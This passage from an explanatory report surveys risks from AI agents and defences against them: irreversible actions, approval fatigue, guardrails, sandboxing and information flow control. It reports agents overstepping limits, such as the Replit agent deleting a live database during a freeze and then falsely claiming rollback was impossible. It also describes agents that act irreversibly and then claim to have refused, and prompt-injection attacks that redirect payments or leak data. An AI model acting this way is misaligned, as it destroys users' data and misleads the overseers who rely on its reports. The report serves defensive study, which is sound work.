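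Undoing a mistake can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original text but erased the later change, whereas a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later change. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

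Another experiment tested what happens to an unsaved draft when an agent closes a browser tab. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a richer editor was lost in all three. These results are good evidence that "close tab" can't have one correct label, but the tests were small and used invented text, so they don't show how often recovery fails.

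Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls without information about what happened outside the exchange with the model. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, so the irreversible share may rise as agents take on other work.

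### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. Fortune (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

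Development and live data shared one database, and the agent had direct access to it. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, so the database accepted the deletion command. A check for malicious input would have found nothing because nobody had attacked the agent, and a check of the agent's credentials would have approved the deletion. A rule based on consequences would have held the command for approval regardless of why the model issued it, provided that software outside the model enforced the rule.

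The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. If Lemkin had believed the agent, a reversible deletion could have become permanent in practice. The agent also attributed its behaviour to panic, but a model's later explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of their cause. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found a related failure in tests, in which agents carried out irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. People therefore need to check the effects of an agent's actions, and the options for recovery, without relying on its report.

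Fortune reports that Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. Its current documentation states that the agent can't modify the live database. If a user removes a live database by mistake, Replit's support team can recover it within seven days, after which the deletion is permanent.

Actions covered by that seven-day rule are hard to classify in the phone taxonomy, because recovery both has a time limit and needs outside help, but annotators had to choose a single reversibility label for each action. This may be one reason the first two annotators agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time.

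### Testing whether models can judge consequences

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues also tested whether models could use the taxonomy. Fifteen people recorded 250 actions in a simulated iPhone environment, choosing ones they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. The researchers added 1,319 samples from two older datasets, MoTIF and AndroidControl. Annotators classified each completed action and rated its overall impact as "minimal" if an agent could go ahead alone, "moderate" if they would want to confirm it, and "significant" if they would rather do it themselves.

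The annotators rated 73.2% of the new actions as moderate or significant, compared with 7.8% in AndroidControl and 1.9% in MoTIF. Most of the older samples involved browsing and searching. An agent could therefore do well on those datasets while facing few actions that called for caution.

Five models then predicted the overall level of the 209 usable new actions. GPT-4, working from screenshots, agreed with the annotators on 25.8% of them without the taxonomy and 51.2% with it. Adding worked examples and step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58.4%, the best result in the study. Four of the five models improved with the taxonomy, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did best without it, at 56.0%.

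A program that always answered "moderate" would have matched or beaten 14 of the study's 20 scores, because annotators had rated 49.3% of the actions as moderate. The models often overestimated impact, as when GPT-4 rated clearing an already empty calculator history as significant. Their accuracy on reversibility ranged from 46.6% to 67.1%. The researchers did not test execution verification or impact scope because nearly all the recorded actions had immediate, visible results. The study therefore provides no evidence on delayed harm or unnoticed failures.

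All five models are now obsolete, and later studies ask a more practical question: whether a checker can recognise harmful behaviour while an agent works. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Sentinel*, collected 204 records of agents using Android phones, half of them unsafe. They sorted the risks into ten categories. Seven cover harm that an agent causes despite an innocent request:

- destructive operations
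- privacy violations
- evading security
- manipulating the interface
- wasting resources
- breaking rules
- automating too much

The other three are malicious use, harmful content and prompt injection. The researchers attribute all three to the user, which is misleading when someone else planted the instructions.

The checker OS-Sentinel combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. The rules look for changed system files and sensitive text such as card numbers, while the model evaluates the screen and the agent's actions. If either finds a problem, the checker reports the behaviour as unsafe. Its best accuracy was 71.7%, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 60.2% for the same model without the rules. It was much worse at finding the step where the unsafe behaviour began, scoring at most 31.4 out of 100.

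Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *MobileGrail* that the labels are part of the problem. OS-Sentinel's benchmark can mark a step as unsafe when the agent has only opened an app. *MobileGrail* introduces 32 phone applications that record what every action changes, and it labels an action unsafe only if it has a verified harmful effect. It also pairs 210 harmful sequences with legitimate ones that perform the same operations.

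On these pairs, OS-Sentinel stopped 39.3% of violations and interrupted 57.1% of legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped 95.5% and interrupted 7.6%. Gemini had an advantage, because it received detailed rules for each application and had annotated the researchers' training data. Even so, current models can be much better at telling violations from legitimate tasks than the 2025 results suggest, at least when they are given written rules. *SeerGuard* (2026) instead predicts what an action will lead to before the phone carries it out.

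### When consequences are not enough

Two actions can have the same effects even though only one is acceptable. *MobileGrail* tested this with 35 pairs of matching steps, such as the same operation with and without the user's authorisation. A small model judged both steps correctly in 22 pairs when it kept a record of what the user had authorised, and in seven pairs when it did not. The phone taxonomy would give both steps in a pair the same labels, because its "user intent" category records the kind of task, such as a transaction, not whether the user agreed to it.

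A classification can also be correct for the action an agent plans but not for the one it takes, for example when the agent misreads a button. And because the method classifies actions, it misses harm caused by a failure to act, such as when the assistant forgets to cancel a free trial and the user is charged.

Small actions that add up are harder to deal with. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score an agent's proposed tool calls for reversibility, from 0 to 1, and block those below 0.80. They give a sequence the score of its weakest step:

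score of sequence = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

This works well for a sequence with one irreversible step, because that step brings the sequence's score to zero. But suppose cancelling a booking costs a small fee and scores 0.9. A sequence of a hundred such cancellations also scores 0.9, so the check allows them all, and the user pays a hundred fees.

POLAR's results also show that blocking whatever is hard to undo can keep agents from completing tasks, because customers sometimes want irreversible actions. POLAR improved agents' performance on customer-service tasks in only eight of 18 combinations of model and subject, and stronger agents often did worse with it. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the blocking prevented.

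Some accumulated risks come from a particular combination of actions, such as reading private data and then contacting an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that, once an agent has read data, treats any later action that could send data out as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. On recordings of earlier agent runs, the guard would have paused all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. Catching the 11 additional attack actions depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can carry data.

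That guard records one kind of event but doesn't add up amounts. For money, a designer can limit the total as well as each payment. If the assistant may spend up to £25 per order without asking, twenty orders of £20 will all pass, but a monthly limit of £100 would stop the sixth. Privacy and reputation have no unit that can be added up in this way. An assistant might tell one supplier a user's travel dates, another their home address and a third who installed their alarm. Each disclosure is minor, and no running total shows when the combination has become dangerous.

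## Risks where agents rely on people's instructions and approval

Rules based on consequences often lead the agent to ask a person, so they protect the user only if that person can give a sound answer. Something can go wrong at each step of the interface between person and agent. The user gives an instruction, and the agent interprets it. The agent reports what it has found or done, then asks for approval of its next action. The user decides, usually from a few lines on a screen.

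### Instructions that leave something out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two incidents that involved no attacker, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its agents. One user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

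It can be hard to tell what a user has authorised even when the danger is obvious. Anthropic built an automated checker to approve or block actions in place of a person, and tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The checker missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't explicitly authorised it to overwrite the code's shared history.

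Delegation between agents adds to the problem. When one agent gives part of its task to another, the second agent receives the first agent's instruction instead of the user's and cannot tell which parts the user asked for. Anthropic therefore checks the task against what the user wrote at the handover.

### Confident reports

OWASP's threats guide covers users' misplaced trust in agents under T15, human manipulation. In its example, a planted instruction makes a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with an attacker's. The user trusts the assistant's answer and transfers the money. A check on the agent's own payments would not stop this transfer, because the user makes it.

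The matching entry in the agentic top ten is ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker tampers with the memory an assistant uses to verify a supplier payment. The assistant calls the payment safe because "policy requirements were verified", and a finance worker approves the fraudulent payment. The organisation has an approval step, but the worker's reason for approving comes from the agent.

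Both entries are about attackers, but an agent can mislead a user just as easily by confidently stating an honest mistake. Some users are already wary. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those surveyed, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. About three-quarters reviewed an agent's changes by hand. That is practical for code, but someone whose assistant reports that it has "verified" a supplier may have nothing to inspect.

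### What the approval screen leaves out

An approval request can be accurate but give the user little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had seen a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

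Sometimes even a full description of an action isn't enough for a person to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use the email tool, and the file has an ordinary name, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

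The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's stated rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
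| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

According to the last screen, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on how several steps were linked, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

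### Too many requests

OWASP's T10, overwhelming the human in the loop, describes attackers who wear reviewers down with excessive requests, time pressure and complicated decisions. OWASP's agentic top ten has no separate entry for this. Reviewers also tire during ordinary work. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about permissions, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

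Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. A controlled study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. It changed the text of one request during a coding session to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

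Anthropic published the study to support its automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own files. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest screen. But reviewing was their only task. Half of the requests were also unsafe, and people probably check more carefully when they expect to find a problem.

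The effect of volume is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a user gets 200 requests a day and one is harmful, with an equal chance of coming at any point. As a simplification of Anthropic's results, assume the user catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. The chance of catching the harmful one is then:

(50/200 × 17%) + (150/200 × 5%) = 8%

If a rule cuts the list to ten requests, including the harmful one, the user's chance of catching it about doubles, to 17%. The user would still approve it about five times in six.

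A short list also makes it practical to read each request carefully. At 33 seconds each, roughly the median for the consequence screen, 200 requests would take an hour and 50 minutes, while ten would take five and a half minutes. If the user did as well as the volunteers with that screen, the chance of catching the harmful request would be 76%. This is optimistic, because far more than one in ten of the requests those volunteers saw were unsafe.

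The calculation assumes that the rule keeps the harmful request on the list. If the rule approves it automatically, the user never sees it. With catch rates of 17% for the short list and 8% for the full list, the short list is better only if the rule keeps the harmful request more than 47% of the time.

Users don't necessarily write good permission rules for agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these excess actions. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They received an average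 of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excess actions.

The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they made most decisions themselves. People had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that ran. Fewer requests therefore don't guarantee closer scrutiny, although an 18-action day is probably too short to test fatigue. Some approvals may also have been sensible. Even among people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. The task hadn't included this call, but few travellers would mind it. Yan also added later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

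### Responsibility after an approval

If one of those 133 approvals had caused a real loss, the log would have shown that the user agreed to the action. The user could then look responsible even if the screen had omitted the harmful part. In Doshi and colleagues' calendar case, a log that recorded only "approved" would not distinguish the new meeting time, which the user accepted, from the email that revealed the medical appointment.

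To address T8, repudiation and untraceability, OWASP recommends signed logs that nobody can alter, and alerts when someone approves a high-risk request that a reviewer had earlier refused. Signed logs can show whether a person approved something, but to show what the person agreed to, an organisation also needs to keep the text of the approval screen and the tool calls that followed.

### Risks in ordinary jobs

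La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, look at what could go wrong when agents do or assist with ordinary work. Their taxonomy, from August 2026, is based on three layers:

- technical capability, which covers the agents, their goals and their environment
- human interaction, which covers how workers use agents and respond to them
- systemic impact, which covers effects on organisations and society

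The researchers used the language model GPT-4o mini to apply these layers to 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. The model generated 8,356 risk scenarios, rated the severity of each, and recorded whether the agent would assist a worker or do the task alone. The researchers added 222 recorded workplace incidents and 11 failures from a live test of agents. They sorted all the cases using an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks and created new categories for those that didn't fit. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

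Forty-five workers each rated the plausibility of ten generated scenarios from their own line of work, and their average rating was 4.03 out of 5. A second language model rated the full set and gave an average of 4.81.

The largest category, with 30.6% of the generated scenarios, is erroneous actions, such as misreading a situation or giving bad advice. In about 70% of these scenarios, the agent was assisting a worker who could act on the mistake. Capability erosion is second, with 21.3%. Nearly all of its scenarios involve agents assisting people, and most concern workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that most workplace risks from agents arise from how agents and people work together, and that keeping a worker involved doesn't remove the risk.

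Going by the published percentages, about 57% of the generated scenarios involve an agent assisting a worker, but only about 47% belong to the human interaction layer, so whether these risks make up most of the scenarios depends on how one counts. The researchers also told the model to consider that layer, so its share partly reflects their method. They warn that the percentages describe their collection of scenarios, not how often these harms occur.

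The taxonomy is more valuable because it includes slow harms, such as workers ceasing to check an agent's output. Nobody files an incident report when this happens, so a list based on incidents will tend to miss it. This matters for approval because an organisation may still have a reviewer for every important action after the reviewers have lost the habit of judging for themselves.

### Better approval requests

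Microsoft's testers found that human approval failed more consistently than any other control. Version 2.0 of the company's taxonomy treats approval as a security control and recommends several changes to its design.

One mitigation is to split compound actions before asking for approval. In the calendar case, the user would have seen two items, a new meeting time and an email to colleagues. But splitting gives users more to read, and small steps can look harmless on their own, as Ding and colleagues found when they divided tasks between models. A designer can limit both problems by showing the parts on one screen, under a statement of their combined effect.

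Microsoft also recommends that software write the approval request from the agent's tool calls instead of the agent's description of them. Anthropic's automated checker similarly reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad action. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tools' results, the checker did worse on cases where an agent went too far.

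OWASP's guide, by contrast, recommends AI-written explanations to help reviewers decide faster. This is hard to reconcile with its own warning about misplaced trust, unless the explanations come from recorded tool calls. Reviewers would still need those calls translated into plain language, and software makes mistakes at that too. For example, Yan built a classifier that labels tools by consequences such as spending or deleting. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a user's "never" rule should have blocked.

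Approval should also become stricter as actions become harder to reverse and could do more damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of users said they already checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But users can't always tell from a command whether it can be undone, so the researchers recommend showing this on the screen. The stage at which the agent asks may also matter. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. People may think harder about a plan, or they may have more opinions about how to do the work.

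Finally, fixed rules should determine when the agent asks for approval, since a model can ignore an instruction to check first. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence in which software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then approves any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The low-risk list has to stay narrow. Anthropic found that nearly half of the coding agent's active command-line users had written their own standing approvals for system commands, and many of these were broad enough to allow practically anything.

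Salerno and colleagues add that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because users may keep approving only out of fatigue. They also suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach, so that the agent doesn't look for another way to do something the user has rejected.

An approval request for the caterer's bill that follows these principles might read: "Pay £640 to a new account. The account number comes from an email that arrived today and differs from the one you used in March. You can't reverse this payment." Software would take the amount and account number from the pending tool call and compare the account number with past payments. The user would then have a reason to phone the caterer before approving.

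## The mitigations and what each can guarantee

Besides human approval, the taxonomies recommend many software safeguards, which protect the user in two ways. A filter that recognises most malicious emails makes the office assistant less likely to pay a fraudster. A payment tool that accepts only five saved payees rules out a payment to anyone else, however convincing the email. Security researchers call the first kind probabilistic and the second deterministic.

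Kim and colleagues match each family of defences to the seven risks in their survey: untrusted interfaces (R1), wrong instructions (R2), unconstrained data flow (R3), model mistakes (R4), leaks (R5), unauthorised actions (R6) and drained resources (R7). The table below regroups those defences by how they work. The last column is inferred from each mechanism, because the survey's table shows which risks each family addresses but not how strong the protection is.

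| Family | What goes in | What it checks | What comes out | Risks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | A request and a credential | Whether the credential covers the request | Permission or refusal | R5, R6, R7 | Rules out actions beyond the credential |
| Isolation | A running program | Which files and addresses it tries to reach | Access or refusal | R2, R3 | Rules out effects outside the permitted area |
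| Input guardrails | Text the model is about to read | Signs of an attack, or the text's source | The text, a cleaned version or nothing | R1 | Lowers a probability, except for fixed lists of sources |
| Output guardrails | A proposed reply or tool call | Harmful content, or a broken rule | The call, a changed version or a block | R2, R4, R5, R6 | Rules out what a fixed rule can specify; otherwise lowers a probability |
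| Information flow control | Labelled data | Whether the labels allow the next action | The action, a block or an approval request | R3, R5, R6 | Rules out forbidden flows if the labels and rules are right |
| Separate planning | The user's request and, apart from it, untrusted data | Nothing; the planner never sees the data | A plan that the data can't change | R2, R3 | Rules out new steps, but not false data |
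| Supply-chain checks | A tool and its description | Reviewer's judgement, signature, version | An approved or rejected tool | R1 | Rules out unnoticed changes; lowers the chance of a bad tool |
| Logging and recovery | A record of actions | Signs of trouble, usually afterwards | An alert or a restored state | R5, R6, R7 | Prevents nothing, but can limit the loss |

Kim and colleagues treat isolation as part of privilege separation, so they assign it the same risks as separate planning, though it clearly limits unauthorised actions too. They also cover human approval, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system obeys a rule) and training models to resist injection, which lowers the probability of R2 and R4.

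### Limits on authority

Least privilege limits an agent's permissions to what its task needs, and least agency does the same for its autonomy. For Tuesday's lunch, the assistant might get a credential that allows one payment of up to £700 to a saved supplier and expires that evening. The payment service checks each call against the credential and refuses anything outside it, so even an attacker who completely controls the model can't widen the permission.

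This check doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has. In the "clean old items" case, the agent had permission for everything it did. Zhou and Zhang (2026) add in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. An assistant that may read a contract may still have no right to send it to an outside service for summarising. Permissions can also outlast the reason for them, as when a queued message goes out after the user has withdrawn approval. Short-lived credentials limit how long an outdated permission can be used. Some systems also keep passwords and keys with an intermediary that carries out permitted requests, so the agent never holds a key it could leak.

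Kim and colleagues studied five vulnerabilities in AutoGPT and found that every patch addressed the consequences of an attack rather than its causes. In one case, a malicious web page could lead the agent to overwrite a configuration file, so the developers made the file read-only. They were probably right to start there, because no reliable fix for injection exists and a read-only file stays the same whatever input the model receives. Kim and colleagues still count the missing injection defence as a gap.

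*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks to test defences, provides some evidence for least agency. In its banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. The model is old and some groups of tasks were small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that has to decide what to do gives an attacker more to influence.

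Tight permissions can reduce the number of tasks agents complete and increase the number of model calls they need. Progent applies rules to each tool call, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested it on three applications. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and 2.6% when tailored to Progent, though the paper warns that its attack may simply have been weak. The drawbacks were clearer. Progent required about 15 times as many model calls, and completed tasks fell from 56.3% to 28.5% in the office workspace. No attack had succeeded there even without Progent, so it brought no measurable security gain in that application.

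### Isolation

A sandbox runs an agent's commands in an environment that can access only listed files and internet addresses. If the agent runs a malicious program there, the program can't read the user's other files or contact an unlisted server.

The list is hard to write. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) points out that fetching a public page is usually harmless, unless the requested address contains confidential data. The list must either allow both kinds of request to a site or block both, because the sandbox checks where a request goes but not what information it carries.

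### Guardrails

An input guardrail checks text before it reaches the model, and an output guardrail checks the model's proposed responses and actions. Some guardrails use fixed rules, such as a list of approved websites. Others use a model to assess whether text looks like an attack or whether an action fits the user's request.

Model-based filters vary widely in how much ordinary work they block. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attack cases that succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence. The filters DeBERTa and PromptArmor both cut this to 7.5%, but agents completed 40% of their tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases, so small differences between defences mean little, but the 50-percentage-point gap in completed tasks is too large to dismiss.

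A low attack success rate may also last only until attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* tested the filter PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but attacks tailored to it succeeded 8.2% of the time. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell from 89.5% to 54.4% with the filter. The success rate can also rise with more attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), one defence that relied on the model leaked secrets in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds.

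The same evaluation found that a fixed output filter alone prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured a fixed rule because the testers had embedded three particular secrets, and a program can search for a known password far more reliably than for every way of mentioning someone's salary. Fixed rules can also be too simple. AutoGPT checked only the first word of a system command against its list of permitted commands, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one on the same line.

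### Two filters that each miss 5%

Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss an attack is:

5% × 5% = 0.25%

Of 10,000 attacks, 25 would get through. But if both filters have the same blind spot, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and 500 get through. The miss rate of each filter alone can't show which figure is closer to the truth. For two filters with the same miss rate *m*, the general formula is:

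chance that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Here *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured such correlations for defences against jailbreaks. The highest was about 0.65, for two detectors that read different layers of the same model. With that value, the two filters together would miss about 3.3% of attacks, because the second would catch only a third of those the first missed.

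A second filter from another company may miss the same attacks as the first. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a finding that when models from different vendors both err, they usually give the same wrong answer. It is probably better to pair a text filter with a check that ignores the text, such as a fixed list of payees, because an attacker who can reword an email until a model accepts it still can't add an account to the list that way.

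Independence also raises the rate of false alarms. If each of two filters wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, independently of the other, together they block 9.75%. Layers can even weaken each other. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a filter that cleans incoming text removes safety instructions that a later guardrail needs.

### Information flow control

Information flow control records where information came from and who may see it, then blocks actions that would break a rule, without trying to recognise attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that labels each piece of data as either *trusted* or *untrusted*, and as either *public* or *secret*. Data made from several sources takes the most restrictive label of each kind, so anything made from a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted.

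Suppose the user asks the assistant to compare the caterer's online price list with a confidential budget and then pay a deposit. Two rules apply:

1. The assistant may pay only if everything in its context is trusted.
2. It may send data to an outside party if the context is trusted, or if that party is allowed to read everything in the context.

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the whole context | May it pay? | May it contact an outside website? |
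|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the budget | Trusted, secret | Trusted, secret | Yes | Yes, since no outsider has influenced it |
| Reads the caterer's price list | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, secret | Only with approval | Only with approval |

The third step changes the context even if the price list contains no attack. A model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can yet reliably trace which words influenced an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the system therefore has to assume they all did. After this step, the assistant can't pay the deposit by itself.

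The order of the steps matters too. If the assistant reads the price list first, its context is untrusted but public, so it can still visit other caterers' websites. It can no longer do so once it opens the budget, so an agent that has been given the rules can browse first.

People can make exceptions. A user who has checked some untrusted text can *endorse* it, which changes its label to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with ten tasks that each need a trusted context. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten tasks separately. *Declassification* similarly lets a user release secret information. A careless exception removes the protection, so the system still depends on the user's judgement.

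The guarantee assumes correct labels, and Kolluri and colleagues exclude poisoned tool descriptions, malicious instructions from the user, and the model's own mistakes. In Doshi and colleagues' calendar case, the user had entered the medical appointment, so the context would probably have counted as trusted and the second rule would have allowed the email that revealed the appointment. A stricter rule that always required a permitted reader for secret data would have stopped the email, but it would also have led to more approval requests.

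Restrictive labels also tend to spread, a problem called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents that pass information to one another, without using a language model. It measured the share of tool calls that handled sensitive information or came from an agent already exposed to it. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced it. No arrangement removed the problem, so designers will still need exceptions.

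### Separating plans from untrusted data

Hiding untrusted text from the planning model prevents some of this spread. The planning model receives the user's request and writes the steps: find the bill, extract the total, pay it. The bill goes into a variable that the planning model can pass along but not read. A second model with no tools reads the bill and puts the total in another variable, which the program passes to the payment tool.

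If the bill contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the second model may well follow it. But that model has no email tool, and the planner never receives the instruction, so the bill can't add a step to the plan. The bill can still contain a false total or a fraudster's account number, and those values would pass through the plan like any others. Separation therefore also needs a check on the data, such as a rule that the account number must come from a trusted source.

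CaMeL, one of the best-known systems of this kind, turns the user's request into a restricted program and tracks the origin of every value. Its fixed plan can't handle a request such as "do whatever the email asks", because the steps depend on text that the planner isn't allowed to read. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack rate, 2.5%, but agents using it completed only 27.5% of their tasks. Other systems let the planner read a variable's contents but restrict the planner afterward. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes a graded version, in which a model that reads a web page keeps only the privileges of that page's source.

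Kolluri and colleagues measured how much agents can gain from better planning. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, an agent with basic labels completed 35.5% of tasks without human help. Hiding untrusted text in variables raised this to 50.1%, and telling the planner about the rules raised it to 59.1%. These figures are for o3-mini, an old model, and newer models may plan around restrictions better.

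### Security gained and work lost

The most recent measurements come from *FLOWSH*, published in November 2026. FLOWSH is a prototype, built mainly at Microsoft, that applies information flow control to the command line, where one short command can start many programs. It labels every file and website that a command uses. It also holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, so it can discard them if they break a rule. It checks network requests before they go out, because a sent message can't be recalled.

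The researchers tested GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, running each three times. For the attacks, they assumed the worst: once malicious text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. These are the results when nobody was available to approve anything:

| Defence | Office tasks completed | Successful attacks | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
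|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 94.1% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Simple information flow control | 35.3% | 0% | 21.3% |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 0% | 61.8% |

Among the defences that stopped every attack, FLOWSH let the agent complete the most tasks, but it still prevented more than a third of the office tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. The lost tasks all combined untrusted text with secrets. FLOWSH completed only six of 27 such runs, but every run that involved only trusted data or only public data. Much of an office assistant's work combines untrusted text with secrets, since it reads strangers' emails alongside the user's private files.

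Having a person approve exceptions recovers most of the loss. FLOWSH then completed 88.2% of the office tasks, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task. The permissive sandbox completed 96.1% but needed 6.7 requests to be equally safe. Kim, Trampert and colleagues assumed an approver who never makes mistakes, but real users do. Even so, in 39 of 45 attacks, the first request the approver saw was for the attack itself, so there were few earlier routine requests to dull their attention. The protection also made tasks take 17–34% longer.

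*MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent tests into attack tests, concludes that no existing defence is both strongly secure and strongly useful against attackers who adapt. The FLOWSH results mostly support this conclusion, unless a careful person is available to handle the exceptions. Few products seem to have tried information flow control. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex, and found that none used it.

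### Supply-chain checks, logs and recovery

Supply-chain checks take place before an agent uses a tool. A reviewer can inspect the tool and add it to an approved directory, and a digital signature can tie the approval to one version of the tool's description. If the operator later changes the description, the signature no longer matches and the application can refuse the tool. This rules out the silent replacement in a rug pull, provided the application checks the signature every time.

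A signature shows who published a tool and that nobody has altered it, but not that the tool is safe. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, GitHub's official server would have passed a signature check because the malicious text was in a public bug report. The chains of tools that Zha and colleagues found were also in servers whose developers meant no harm.

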